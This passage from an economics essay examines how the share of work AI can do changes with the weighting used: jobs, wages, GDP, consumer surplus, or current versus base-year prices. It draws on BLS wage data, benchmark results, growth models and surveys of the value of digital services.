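Nationally, the share of work that people could do from home is below half whether weighted by jobs (37%) or wages (46%), so the choice of weight doesn't change whether they could do "most" American work from home, but it does in many cities. Dingel and Neiman list the ten metropolitan areas, among the hundred largest, with the highest share of jobs that people can do from home. In eight of the ten, the share is below half by jobs but above half by wages. In San Francisco, for example, it is 45% of jobs but 58% of wages, and in Boston 44% and 55%.

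Weighting by wages can also lower a share. In educational services, people could do 83% of jobs from home, but those jobs account for only 71% of the industry's wages. In health care and social assistance, the share falls from 25% to 24%. In both industries, the jobs that people can't do from home pay better on average. Weighting by wages raises the national share only because the opposite is true in most other industries.

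### The American wage bill in May 2025

We can make the same comparison for the office occupations where AI is often thought to be strongest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) lists the number of jobs and the mean pay in each occupational group for May 2025. Multiplying the two gives an estimated wage bill for each group, and the total for all occupations is about $10.8 trillion.

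| Occupational group | Jobs (millions) | Mean annual pay | Share of jobs | Share of wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 11.1 | $145,260 | 7.2% | 14.9% |
| Business and financial operations | 10.5 | $95,230 | 6.8% | 9.2% |
| Computer and mathematical | 5.3 | $120,080 | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| Legal | 1.3 | $139,510 | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Office and administrative support | 17.8 | $51,560 | 11.4% | 8.4% |
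| **All five groups** | **46.0** | **$94,580** | **29.6%** | **40.1%** |
| All occupations | 155.5 | $69,770 | 100% | 100% |

The five groups have 30% of the jobs and 40% of the pay. As in the invented economy, only office support has a smaller share of pay than of jobs. The other four groups have 18% of the jobs and 32% of the pay.

These shares aren't estimates of what AI can do, but if AI could do all the work in these five groups and none elsewhere, it would cover 30% of work by jobs and 40% by wages, both short of half. To reach 50%, it would also have to do about 29% of the remaining work when weighted by jobs, or about 17% when weighted by wages. Under either weight, AI couldn't do "most" American work without doing a fair amount in sales, teaching, health care, transport and the other remaining groups.

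Some of those groups also get more weight when work is counted by wages. Healthcare practitioners, who include doctors and registered nurses, hold 6.3% of the jobs but earn 9.8% of the pay. If AI can read scans and write up notes but can't treat patients in person, weighting by wages increases the effect of that weakness as well as of AI's strengths elsewhere.

For most occupations, the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates annual pay by multiplying the hourly wage by 2,080 hours, a full-time year, so a part-time waiter counts as a full-time one. This overstates the wage bill in occupations with many part-timers and so probably understates the five groups' share of pay. The survey also leaves out overtime pay, most benefits, and partners in unincorporated firms, who include some well-paid lawyers.

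### Measures that already count money

Ben Mann's Economic Turing Test is the best-known definition that weights jobs by money. Mann described it in a July 2025 podcast interview, transcribed in *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), and said the idea wasn't originally his. In the test, an employer tries out an AI agent for one to three months, without knowing it is an AI, and then decides whether to hire it. To extend the test from one job to the whole economy, Mann proposed a "market basket of jobs", modelled on the basket of goods that statisticians use to track inflation. He set the threshold at about 50% of "money-weighted" jobs.

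Mann didn't explain "money-weighted", but the comparison with inflation suggests that each job would count in proportion to what employers spend on it, which is roughly its wage bill. A price index weights goods in the same way, by what people spend on them. According to the notes to the episode, Lenny's Newsletter's *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, AGI by this test is likely by 2027 or 2028.

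Because Mann's test counts whole jobs, the result also depends on how much of a job AI must be able to do. If employers in the invented economy would hire an agent that can do 80% of a job, both office support and software, finance and law pass. Together they have 40% of the workers but 56% of the pay, so AI counts as transformative. If employers insist on 90%, only software, finance and law passes, with 41% of the pay, and AI doesn't count as transformative. Mann said that the exact threshold doesn't matter much, because crossing any similar threshold would signal very large effects on growth and employment. That is reasonable if the test is only a rough signal, but the exact threshold matters if a contract or a law depends on the date AI passes.

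*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) also weights work by wages. It estimates that AI tools could perform skills worth 11.7% of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion. Counting only technology occupations, the figure is 2.2%. The paper describes each of 923 occupations by the skills it needs, drawn from a list of more than 32,000, and catalogues over 13,000 AI tools using the same list. It counts a skill as automatable if a language model could use existing tools to do the relevant tasks. The index therefore measures what available tools could do, whereas Anthropic's observed exposure draws on how people use its models. The index leaves out robots, and because its catalogue dates from 2025, it is of little use for judging the agents of late 2026.

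Chopra and colleagues also report that AI could perform about 16% of classified labour tasks, a figure not weighted by wages. Their wage-weighted figure is lower, the reverse of the pattern in Dingel and Neiman's study. If both figures cover the same work, AI tools in 2025 were better at lower-paid tasks. But the paper explains the 16% only briefly, so the gap may come from a difference in method.

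"Wage-weighted" isn't a complete specification either, because it leaves open whether to use the median or the mean wage. The index uses each occupation's median, but a wage bill requires the mean, because total pay is the number of workers times their mean pay. The two differ most where a few people earn a great deal. In the May 2025 figures, the median hourly wage is 27% below the mean in legal occupations but only 8% below it in office support, so using medians shifts weight from legal work to office support.

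Every task in an occupation is also given the same wage. An hour a lawyer spends filing papers counts as much as an hour arguing in court, though the firm could pay someone else much less to do the filing. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that wage weighting hides such differences within occupations. If AI can do the filing but not the arguing, an index built this way overstates the value of what AI can do.

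Pricing each task would avoid this problem, and freelance markets do that. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, consists of more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelancing site Upwork, for which clients had paid over $1 million in total. The coding tasks range from small bug fixes to a feature worth $32,000, and the management tasks involve choosing the best of several technical proposals. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of AI benchmarks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the management tasks, together worth about $403,000, or roughly 40% of the total. These scores are out of date, since far stronger models have replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

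These numbers don't show that the model did better when measured by money than by tasks. Its overall share of tasks solved must be between 26.2% and 44.9%, depending on the mix of coding and management tasks, and 40% lies inside that range. The success rates and the earnings may also cover different sets of tasks.

In principle, though, the share of tasks solved can differ widely from the share of money earned. A model that completed nine bug fixes at $250 each but failed to build one $32,000 feature would have solved 90% of the tasks and earned less than 7% of the money. A client's payment for a finished feature also differs as a weight from a programmer's wage, because it can cover the freelancer's equipment, unpaid time spent finding work, and profit as well as labour.

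## Labour income or total output

GDP includes wages and also income from capital, such as profits, interest and rent. The rent includes an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes, even though no money changes hands. Anyone who takes "economically valuable" to refer to everything the economy produces, and not just to pay, has to decide how to treat this income.

In the United States, workers receive roughly 60% of national income. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic, uses 60% as the conventional value. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) gets an average of 57.6% for 2018–22 by assuming that self-employed people earn the same hourly wage as employees in their industry. The $10.8 trillion wage bill in the employer survey is only about a third of American GDP, which is over $30 trillion.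 This share is much lower than the other two figures mainly because the survey leaves out the self-employed and most benefits.

### Adding capital to the invented economy

The hundred workers earn $136,700 a week. If that is 60% of output, output is $136,700 ÷ 0.6, or about $227,800, and the owners of capital receive the other $91,100. The work that AI can do is still worth $77,190 in wages, so its share of output is:

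77,190 ÷ 227,800 = **33.9%**

The same AI covered 56.5% of the wage bill. In general:

**share of output covered = labour share × wage-weighted coverage**

With a labour share of 60%, human work makes up at most 60% of output, so AI would have to do 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 83%, of all labour by value to cover half of output. In the invented economy, an AI that could do all the software, finance, law, office support and nursing work would still cover only 44% of output. To reach half, it would also need to do more than a third of the work in building, repair, shops, kitchens and cleaning.

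Total output is a reasonable denominator for measuring how much of the economy's income depends on work that AI can do. It fits the Charter less well, because the Charter compares AI with humans, and total output includes things no human does, such as the housing that owner-occupied homes provide. Including the rental value of those homes in the denominator, but never in the share AI can cover, only makes a given threshold harder to reach. If labour income is 60% of output, a threshold of 30% of output is the same test as 50% of labour income.

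### Turning GDP shares into weights

Capital's income can also stay in the total without counting as uncovered, if each sector's output is divided among the people who work there. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, use weights of this kind to estimate how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy. They ran five AI models on 220 professional tasks from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, five from each of 44 occupations in nine sectors. Their weight for an occupation is:

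**sector's share of GDP × occupation's share of the sector's employment**

The nine sectors' GDP shares are scaled to add up to 100%, and each sector's share is divided among its occupations in the benchmark in proportion to employment. If a sector has a scaled share of 10% and its two sampled occupations employ 300,000 and 100,000 people, their weights are 7.5% and 2.5%.

Zeinali and colleagues considered weighting by wage bills instead but rejected it because wages already enter their measure of value. When an AI's output matches or beats an expert's, they credit the AI with the hours the expert took times the median hourly wage in that occupation. If a lawyer earns four times as much as a clerk, an hour of successful legal work already counts four times as much as an hour of clerical work, and wage-bill weights would make it count sixteen times as much.

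This is a good reason for a measure in dollars, but it doesn't apply to coverage. The share of a job that AI can do doesn't include wages, so weighting it by wages counts them only once. GDP weights don't completely remove the double counting either, since a sector's GDP includes the wages it pays. The other reason, which applies better to coverage, is that weighting sectors by wages would match their shares of GDP only if every sector had the same ratio of output to wages.

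One problem with GDP weights is that they credit workers in a capital-heavy sector with what its buildings and machines earn. In *Joules-to-GDP*, two personal-service occupations, concierges and recreation workers, together employ 350,000 people and get 3.91% of the weight, while 1.65 million software developers get 3.22%. Each concierge or recreation worker therefore counts nearly six times as much as a software developer. Capital is probably not the only cause, because the few occupations sampled from each sector share all of that sector's weight, however few people they employ.

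In the invented economy, whether AI does "most" of the work can depend on which workers are credited with the capital income. Suppose $40,000 of the weekly capital income is rent on housing, and the other $51,100 is spread across the five occupations in proportion to their wages. If the rent is credited to the building and repair workers who maintain the houses, coverage is 47.4%. If it is credited to the office staff who handle the leases, coverage is 60.6%, so AI does "most" of the work only in the second case.

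If every sector had the same labour share, GDP weights would give the same 56.5% as wage weights. The two results differ only because some sectors use more capital than others, which is weak evidence of what AI can do. Wages are therefore the better weight for coverage, unless we can determine how much of a sector's capital income its workers are responsible for.

### From coverage to growth

Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, gives economists a standard way to connect a share of GDP with AI's effect on output. It holds that a cost saving in one activity raises total output by roughly the percentage saved times that activity's share of GDP. If transport makes up 5% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, output rises by about 0.5%, because the economy can provide the same transport with resources worth 0.5% of GDP left over.

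Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applies the theorem to AI over ten years:

1. **Exposed work: 20%.** Acemoglu starts with the task ratings by Eloundou and co-authors, drops every task in which AI would affect half the activities or fewer, and weights occupations by their wage bills.
2. **Work that AI will profitably affect: 4.6%.** A study of computer vision found that automation would pay within ten years for 23% of exposed tasks. Acemoglu extends this rate to all AI, and 20% × 23% is 4.6%.
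3. **Saving in labour costs: 27%.** This is the average from two experiments, one in which people wrote 40% faster with ChatGPT and one in which customer service staff worked 14% faster with an AI assistant.
4. **Saving in total costs: 14.4%.** Labour accounts for 53.5% of costs in the industries concerned, and 27% × 53.5% is 14.4%.
5. **Gain in productivity: 0.66%.** This is 4.6% × 14.4%.

The last figure is a rise in total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital). Acemoglu estimates that GDP would be 0.93–1.16% higher after ten years, allowing for extra investment.

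The first step treats 20% of the wage bill as 20% of GDP, which counts some of capital's income as wages. The fourth step corrects this by applying the saving only to labour's share of costs. Pay for the exposed work is in effect 20% × 53.5%, or about 11%, of GDP.

The pass rule lets AI cost as much as a person, so AI could cover all the work in the economy without raising output through lower costs. If AI saved 27% of labour costs on everything it can do in the invented economy, output would rise by roughly 33.9% × 27%, or 9%.

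Acemoglu's inputs are now old. The writing experiment used ChatGPT-3.5, and Acemoglu admits that extending a rate from computer vision to all AI is a big step. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects more to what the estimate leaves out, especially AI's effect on research, which it argues could double the rate of productivity growth. Korinek and colleagues include research and find that it adds little by 2030, partly because better ideas take decades to accumulate. But they leave out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up, and describe their result as probably a lower bound.

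### Why the rule fails for large changes

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes, because it holds each activity's share of GDP fixed and a large saving changes those shares. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, which means firms can't easily replace one kind of work with another. As AI makes some tasks cheaper, those tasks take up a smaller share of spending, and further savings on them matter less.

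They give an example in which AI affects 30% of the economy's labour tasks, does 40% of the work in those tasks, and reduces its cost by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale (about 36%). With a labour share of 60%, the theorem gives:

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = **0.032**

The exact answer in their model is 0.029, so the shortcut is about a tenth too high. In their most extreme scenario, the shortcut gives 0.144 and the exact formula gives about 0.122. These errors are noticeable but much too small to explain the disagreement between Acemoglu and people who expect AI to transform the economy. They disagree mostly about how much work AI will do and how much it will save.

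Large changes also increase the capital stock. In the extreme scenario, productivity is 13% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, but GDP is 32% higher because the capital stock also grows by more than half.

### The $100 billion trigger

OpenAI's old agreement with Microsoft reportedly set a profit threshold based on money that AI actually earns. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises a report by The Information that the agreement defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, and also required them to generate the maximum returns owed to early investors, around $100 billion.

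The definition mattered because Microsoft's rights depended on it. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI prematurely. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the companies had agreed to have an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI, and that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032, even after AGI. The announcement didn't specify how the panel should measure "most" work. Willison notes that in February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition of AGI had not changed.

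Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft removed the link between AGI and payment. OpenAI (2026) said its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The statement doesn't mention AGI, but The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the AGI clause is gone.

A profit trigger is much easier to check than a share of all work, which is an advantage in a contract. But profit depends on competition and costs as well as on what AI can do. A company with few rivals could earn $100 billion from AI that does a small part of the economy's work, since that sum is about 0.3% of one year's American GDP. If many companies sold equally good AI, it could do most of the work while competition kept prices close to costs and left little profit for any of them.

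### Growth as a milestone

Economic growth is a broader test than one company's profits. METR's list of definitions includes world economic growth of 10% a year, several times the usual rate. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios for the American economy show how a growth test relates to the share of work AI does. The table's second and third columns weight tasks by their share of labour pay in 2024, and the last column is derived from the labour share.

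| Scenario for 2030 | Labour tasks AI affects | Labour tasks done with AI | Annual GDP growth | Labour share | Labour AI must cover to reach half of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 4% | 2.4% | 59.4% | 84% |
| Substantial | 30% | 12% | 5.4% | 56.1% | 89% |
| Extreme | 50% | 30% | 15.4% | 45.2% | Impossible |

In the extreme scenario, growth is well above 10% although AI is involved in only 30% of labour by value. At the 2024 labour share of 60%, that labour is worth 18% of output. The substantial scenario fails the growth test, though its growth of 5.4% would exceed the 4.7% the United States reached in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom.

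Growth also measures how fast output is changing, not how much of the work AI does. If AI took over nearly all work and then stopped improving, growth could fall below 10% while AI's share of the work stayed close to 100%. AI can also pass a growth test only if firms adopt it. Slow growth would therefore be weak evidence that AI couldn't do most of the work, although fast growth would be strong evidence that it had changed the economy.

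### A shrinking labour share

The labour share of income has so far been fixed at 60%, but AI could reduce it. When a firm replaces a worker with AI, the pay for that work goes to the owners of the AI and the computers it runs on, so the whole wage moves from labour to capital even if the firm saves very little. The tasks that people still do become relatively more expensive and take up a larger share of spending, which offsets some of the loss to labour.

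In the substantial scenario, the labour share falls by about four percentage points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. In the extreme scenario, it falls to 45.2%, or to between 41.2% and 49.1% when Korinek and colleagues vary how easily the economy can add capital. Total pay in 2030 is almost the same as it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81% higher.

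If the labour share is below 50%, AI cannot reach the output threshold. It could do everything that people are still paid to do and yet cover less than half of output, because the rest is already capital income. This is perverse because some of that capital income is payment for work that AI has taken over from people. A definition can avoid this result by counting AI's own earnings as covered work or by using weights from before AI took over. The first option has the added difficulty that the price of automated work may fall.

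Korinek and colleagues don't attach probabilities to their scenarios. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the model for general readers, reports that some of the economists who reviewed it thought the extreme scenario is better read as a thought experiment. The researchers also surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's future abilities and use, and ran the complete sets of answers through the model. The median labour share for 2030 was 57.2%. At that share, AI would have to cover about 87% of labour to reach half of output.

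## Market prices or benefit to people

Wages, output and profit all measure value by the money that changes hands. "Economically valuable" could instead refer to how much better off the work makes people. A free phone map can save its user an hour of being lost, while a lawsuit can cost millions and leave the two sides no richer in total. A welfare base, which weights work by the benefit it brings, would give the map more weight than a measure based on prices would, and the lawsuit less.

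### Water and diamonds

People can't live without water, yet it costs far less than diamonds, which hardly anyone needs. Adam Smith described this puzzle in 1776. Economists later solved it by separating the value of the last unit from the value of all the units. Water is plentiful, so the last unit goes to some minor use, such as watering a garden, and the price of water matches the value of that use.

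Suppose a household can buy water in blocks, each costing $200 a year.

| Use of the block | Most the household would pay | Price | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking and cooking | $5,000 | $200 | $4,800 |
| Washing | $2,000 | $200 | $1,800 |
| Laundry and cleaning | $700 | $200 | $500 |
| Garden | $200 | $200 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$7,900** | **$800** | **$7,100** |

The second column is the household's demand curve. A fifth block, for a paddling pool, would be worth only $100, so the household doesn't buy it. Price times quantity is $800, but the total benefit is $7,900. The $7,100 difference is consumer surplus, which *How much is social media worth?* describes as the area under the demand curve and above the price. If the household also spends $800 on a diamond for which it would have paid at most $1,000, the water and the diamond count equally by price, but the water counts nearly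 eight times as much by total benefit.

The choice between valuing the last unit of work and valuing the total depends on how much work AI would take over. If one of a town's fifty water engineers stopped working, the town would lose the least urgent repairs, which are worth roughly that engineer's pay. If all fifty stopped, the town would lose its water supply, which is worth far more than their combined pay. The Charter's definition concerns most of the work in an economy, which favours measuring total benefit.

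But total benefits can't be added up across groups of workers. The town's water depends on engineers, pump operators and the people who keep the electricity on, and losing any one of these groups would cost the household its whole $7,100. Crediting each group with that sum would count the same surplus three times. Wages avoid this problem because employers divide a fixed sum among their workers.

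### Where price and benefit part

A welfare base would give more weight to free digital services. The national accounts value what users consume at zero because users pay nothing for it (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2019, *GDP-B*). Many of these services earn money from advertising, but that revenue needn't match what users gain. GDP can even fall while people become better off, as when Wikipedia displaced printed encyclopedias. Brynjolfsson gave photography as another example in a 2025 talk, *GDP-B*. People took 80 billion photos in 2000 and 1.6 trillion in 2021, while the cost of each fell from about 50 cents to nothing. Wage weights count the programmers who run a free service, often at high pay, but that pay doesn't rise in step with the number of users.

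Most public services have no market price either, so statisticians usually value them at what they cost to provide. A police force that costs $10 million counts as $10 million of output whether or not it prevents much crime. If AI let a tax office do the same work on half the budget, the recorded value of that work would halve. Counting work by its benefit to people would give more weight to services that bring more benefit than they cost, which probably include vaccination and primary schooling, and less weight to wasteful ones.

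Work that harms third parties would count for less. The price of a factory's goods covers wages and materials but not the asthma the factory causes in its neighbours. Economists call such side effects externalities. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* points out that accidents and pollution can even raise GDP, because people spend money on repairs and cleaning up. Work with good externalities would count for more, such as a scientist's work on a discovery that anyone can use for free.

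AI-written content may have harmful externalities of its own. In the model in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026), every piece of AI content adds to the noise readers must search through. As the cost of producing this content falls towards zero, its volume grows and prices fall. If readers dislike noise enough, those who care most about quality leave the market, and their loss exceeds what everyone else gains from lower prices. The paper shows that cheaper content could make people worse off overall, but it doesn't estimate whether this is happening.

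Some work mainly moves gains from one party to another. Suppose two companies dispute a $10 million royalty and each spends $1 million on lawyers. Whichever company wins, together they end up $2 million poorer, yet the legal work counts as $2 million of output. Rival soft-drink adverts can also cancel each other out, and a trader who gets the news a millisecond early gains what slower traders lose. Measuring work by its benefit to people would give such work less weight, though not zero, since lawsuits also discourage people from breaking contracts, adverts tell buyers about new products, and trading helps direct money to better firms.

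In the invented economy, where wage-weighted coverage is 56.5%, these corrections change the figure in different directions. Suppose a quarter of the pay in software, finance and law is for work that only moves gains from some people to others, and so counts for nothing. Suppose also that nursing is worth twice what nurses earn. Finally, suppose programmers in the first group run free services that give users $22,400 of benefit a week on top of the programmers' pay, and that AI can do 90% of that work too.

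| Weights | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Wages | 56.5% |
| Wages, without the transfers | 52.6% |
| Wages, with nursing counted double | 52.5% |
| Both of these corrections | 48.9% |
| Both, plus the free services | 54.3% |

An analyst who corrects only for transfers and nursing will conclude that AI can't do most of the work, while one who also counts free services will conclude that it can. Partly correcting market values to reflect benefit to people may therefore be worse than not correcting them at all, because the conclusion depends on which corrections the analyst thought of.

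### Paying people to leave Facebook

Correcting the weights properly requires measuring surplus, but a free service has no price to start from. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, measured surplus by offering people money to give services up. In 2016 and 2017 they asked representative samples of American Facebook users whether they would leave Facebook for a month in return for one sum, which varied from person to person between $1 and $1,000. Plotting the share of people who refused each sum gives a demand curve.

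To make people answer honestly, the researchers carried out the choices of one respondent in 200. They paid those who had agreed to leave Facebook only after checking that they had stayed off it. The median user wanted $48.49 to leave in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017, but the margins of error were too wide to establish that the value had fallen.

The researchers also collected 64,940 answers to a cheaper, hypothetical version of the question, about losing a whole category of service for a year. The 2017 medians were $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email, $3,648 for online maps and $322 for social media. Marginal Revolution's *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018) doubts that search engines are worth over $17,000 a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the figure is high partly because many people need search engines for their jobs. If so, the figure includes some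 value that already appears in wages.

The medians for all eight categories add up to about $32,000 a year, nearly half of average American pay. Brynjolfsson presented newer surveys of 33,000 respondents in 2025, in which the estimated surplus from 24 digital categories was $900 a month, or $10,800 a year. That is a third of the earlier total for three times as many categories. The surveys differed in several ways, so neither total is necessarily wrong, but a gap this large makes it hard to use either as a weight.

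Hypothetical answers can also be too low. Collis's *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* reports that people valued Facebook 3.5 times as highly when real money was at stake. But the payment people want for giving something up may overstate how much good it does them. Brynjolfsson's talk cites an estimate by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that a lack of self-control causes 31% of social media use.

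Brynjolfsson, Collis and three other economists propose using such experiments in a new measure called GDP-B, where the B stands for benefits. They add the value people place on free goods to their market income and track how fast the total grows after inflation. Including Facebook alone would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth from 2004 to 2017. GDP-B could show whether a country is becoming better off faster than GDP suggests. It is less useful for coverage because it doesn't divide the value of goods and services among the occupations that produce them.

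### The surplus from generative AI

In a 2025 Wall Street Journal article, *AI's overlooked $97 billion contribution to the economy*, Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans gained about $97 billion in value from generative AI in 2024. They multiplied 82.3 million users by an average value of $98 a month over twelve months. Companies' American revenue from these tools was only about $7 billion.

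The date of that estimate is doubtful. Collis dates the survey behind the $98 figure to the end of 2024, but *What is Generative AI Worth?*, the fuller account by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), dates it to July 2025. It also mentions a smaller survey from December 2024, in which the median user wanted 52 cents to give up AI for a month. If July 2025 is right, the $97 billion estimate is probably too high for 2024.

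The 2026 paper compares two surveys. Each respondent considered one offer, between $1 and $500, for giving up ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and all similar tools for a month.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Mean value per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

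By July 2026 the surplus had reached $183 billion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The increase since March came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly.

In March 2026 the mean was nearly eleven times the median, so a minority of users accounts for most of the surplus. The true mean may be higher, because 12% of respondents refused even $500 and the calculation ignores any value above that. The offers were hypothetical, and some of the surplus may overlap with wages because nearly half of the respondents used AI for work. Even at face value, $183 billion is only about 0.6% of American GDP, so adding it to the denominator would barely change the share of the economy's work that AI can do.

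Much of this benefit arises outside paid work. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated system to classify a representative sample of conversations on consumer accounts, and found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total to more than 70% by July 2025. The share seems to have levelled off since then. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports OpenAI data in which about 68% of requests are unrelated to work. Those data cover individual accounts but not company accounts or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so they probably understate work use, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Signals individual data* (2026). Message shares also don't measure value, since a request for a joke counts as much as a question about a tumour.

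### Keeping prices and reporting where they mislead

The main argument for a welfare base is that it comes closer to the ordinary meaning of "valuable". It is also a better fit than payroll for OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity. Prices may become a worse guide to value as AI improves. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) argues that AI could push the price of a digital good towards zero even when its benefit is immense, while a monopolist could charge a great deal for something that leaves people worse off. Ruan would still keep prices as partial signals of value.

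Prices have practical advantages that matter more for a definition people will argue about. They record what people paid, and governments publish wages for nearly every occupation. They are also hard to manipulate. An AI company that wanted to announce AGI could choose the surplus estimate that suited it, or pay for a new one, but it couldn't easily change the national wage survey. Companies already help produce surplus estimates. NBER's *Estimating Consumer Welfare Gains from Free Online Services* describes a study that valued Facebook in 13 countries through Facebook's own survey platform. The results may still be right, but a contract or law would need a more independent source.

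Surplus also depends on income, a weakness people often attribute only to prices. A rich person may offer $100 for a taxi in the rain when a poor person who needs it more can offer only $20. Asking what people would accept to give something up doesn't solve this, because a poor person may take $20 that a rich person would turn down. In the 13-country study, the median monthly value of Facebook ranged from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway. Norwegians may enjoy Facebook more, but part of the gap probably arises because they are richer and an extra dollar matters less to them.

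An analyst could correct for this by giving more weight to poorer people's dollars. If a dollar matters five times as much to someone with a fifth of the income, the two taxi offers count equally. But people who disagree about inequality will choose different weights, so a welfare base depends on a moral judgement as well as on uncertain surveys.

It is most practical to keep wages as the weights and list the sectors where they misstate benefit most, with the likely direction of each error. For the United States, the list would include free digital services, schools and other public services, polluting industries, and law, advertising and finance. It should also show how large an error would change the conclusion. In the invented economy, for example, coverage would drop below half if transfers made up more than about 39% of the pay in software, finance and law.

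## Fixing the year: when automation changes the weights

Anyone who uses wages as weights also has to choose which year's wages to use. The year matters because automation usually makes work cheaper, and cheaper work counts for less in a total based on current prices.

Suppose AI takes over everything it can do in the invented economy at a tenth of the old wage, and the amount of each kind of work stays the same. The work that AI does used to cost $77,190 a week and now costs $7,719. The rest still costs $59,510. Coverage at the new prices is:

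7,719 ÷ (7,719 + 59,510) = **11.5%**

At the old prices, coverage was 56.5%. AI therefore counts as able to do "most" of the work before anyone uses it, but not once it is in daily use, even though its abilities are the same. Building and repair has gone from 18% of spending to 36%, although people still do nearly all of it at the old wage. A price cut of 23% would have been enough to bring coverage below half.

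If the total counts only what people earn, it excludes payments to AI. Everything left is work that AI can't do, so coverage is zero however much work AI does.

### Farming and textiles

The example assumes that people don't buy more of the work when it gets cheaper. They often do, but they would have to buy nearly eight times as much for AI's work to still make up half of all spending after a 90% price cut.

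Matthew Barnett, in the Epoch AI article that sorted tasks into remote and in-person, gives a historical example of each outcome. Farming made up most of GDP in many pre-industrial societies. As machines took over more of the work, its share shrank, and it is now 1–2% of American GDP. In Britain's Industrial Revolution, powered looms and spinning machines made textile production far more efficient, but the industry's share of the economy grew.

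Which pattern AI follows depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between remote and in-person work. If σ is below 1, work that becomes cheap and plentiful takes a smaller share of spending, as farming did. If σ is above 1, it takes a larger share, as textiles did. Barnett uses a standard production function:

**Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)**

Y is output, R is the amount of remote work, N is the amount of in-person work, and A is the general level of technology. If R and N both start at 1, α is remote work's initial share of income. Barnett sets α at 0.34, the share of tasks that people could do remotely. AI that can do remote work greatly increases R, because companies can run many copies of it.

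If each kind of work earns what its last unit adds to output, remote work's share of income is:

**αR^ρ ÷ (αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ)**

When R rises from 1 to 100 and N stays at 1, the share depends on σ. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and R^ρ is 0.01, so the share is 0.0034 ÷ 0.6634, or about 0.5%. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and R^ρ is 10, so the share is 3.4 ÷ 4.06, or about 84%.

| σ | Remote share of income, before | Remote share, after | Output, as a multiple of its old level |
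|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34% | 0.5% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 34% | 34% | 4.8 |
| 2 | 34% | 84% | 16 |
| 10 | 34% | 97% | 31 |

Every row describes the same AI, which can do all remote work and no in-person work. With base-year weights, its coverage is 34% in every row. With current weights, its coverage ranges from almost nothing to almost everything, and in the last two rows it does "most" of the work even though it can't do any in-person tasks.

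The starting share of 34% gives every task the same value. *Comment on Barnett 2025*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that employers set wages by occupation and that remote work tends to pay better, so α should probably be higher. Raising α to 46%, Dingel and Neiman's share of wages, changes the results only slightly, and much less than changing σ does. The results become 0.8% if σ is 0.5 and 89% if σ is 2.

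### How easily remote work can replace in-person work

Barnett's first estimate of σ comes from the pandemic, when about a third of American workers switched to remote work. GDP fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and part of that fall came from millions of people leaving the labour force. If remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work, output should have fallen much further. Fitting the production function to American data since 2008 gives a σ of 12.9, though Barnett warns that the exact number isn't reliable.

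Barnett also uses the elasticity between skilled and unskilled labour as a stand-in, since remote work is more mental than physical. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most were between 1 and 3. It also found signs of publication bias towards low estimates, which suggests a true value closer to 4. Barnett takes 0.5 as a pessimistic lower bound. Economists often use this value for food and other goods, which are poor substitutes for each other.

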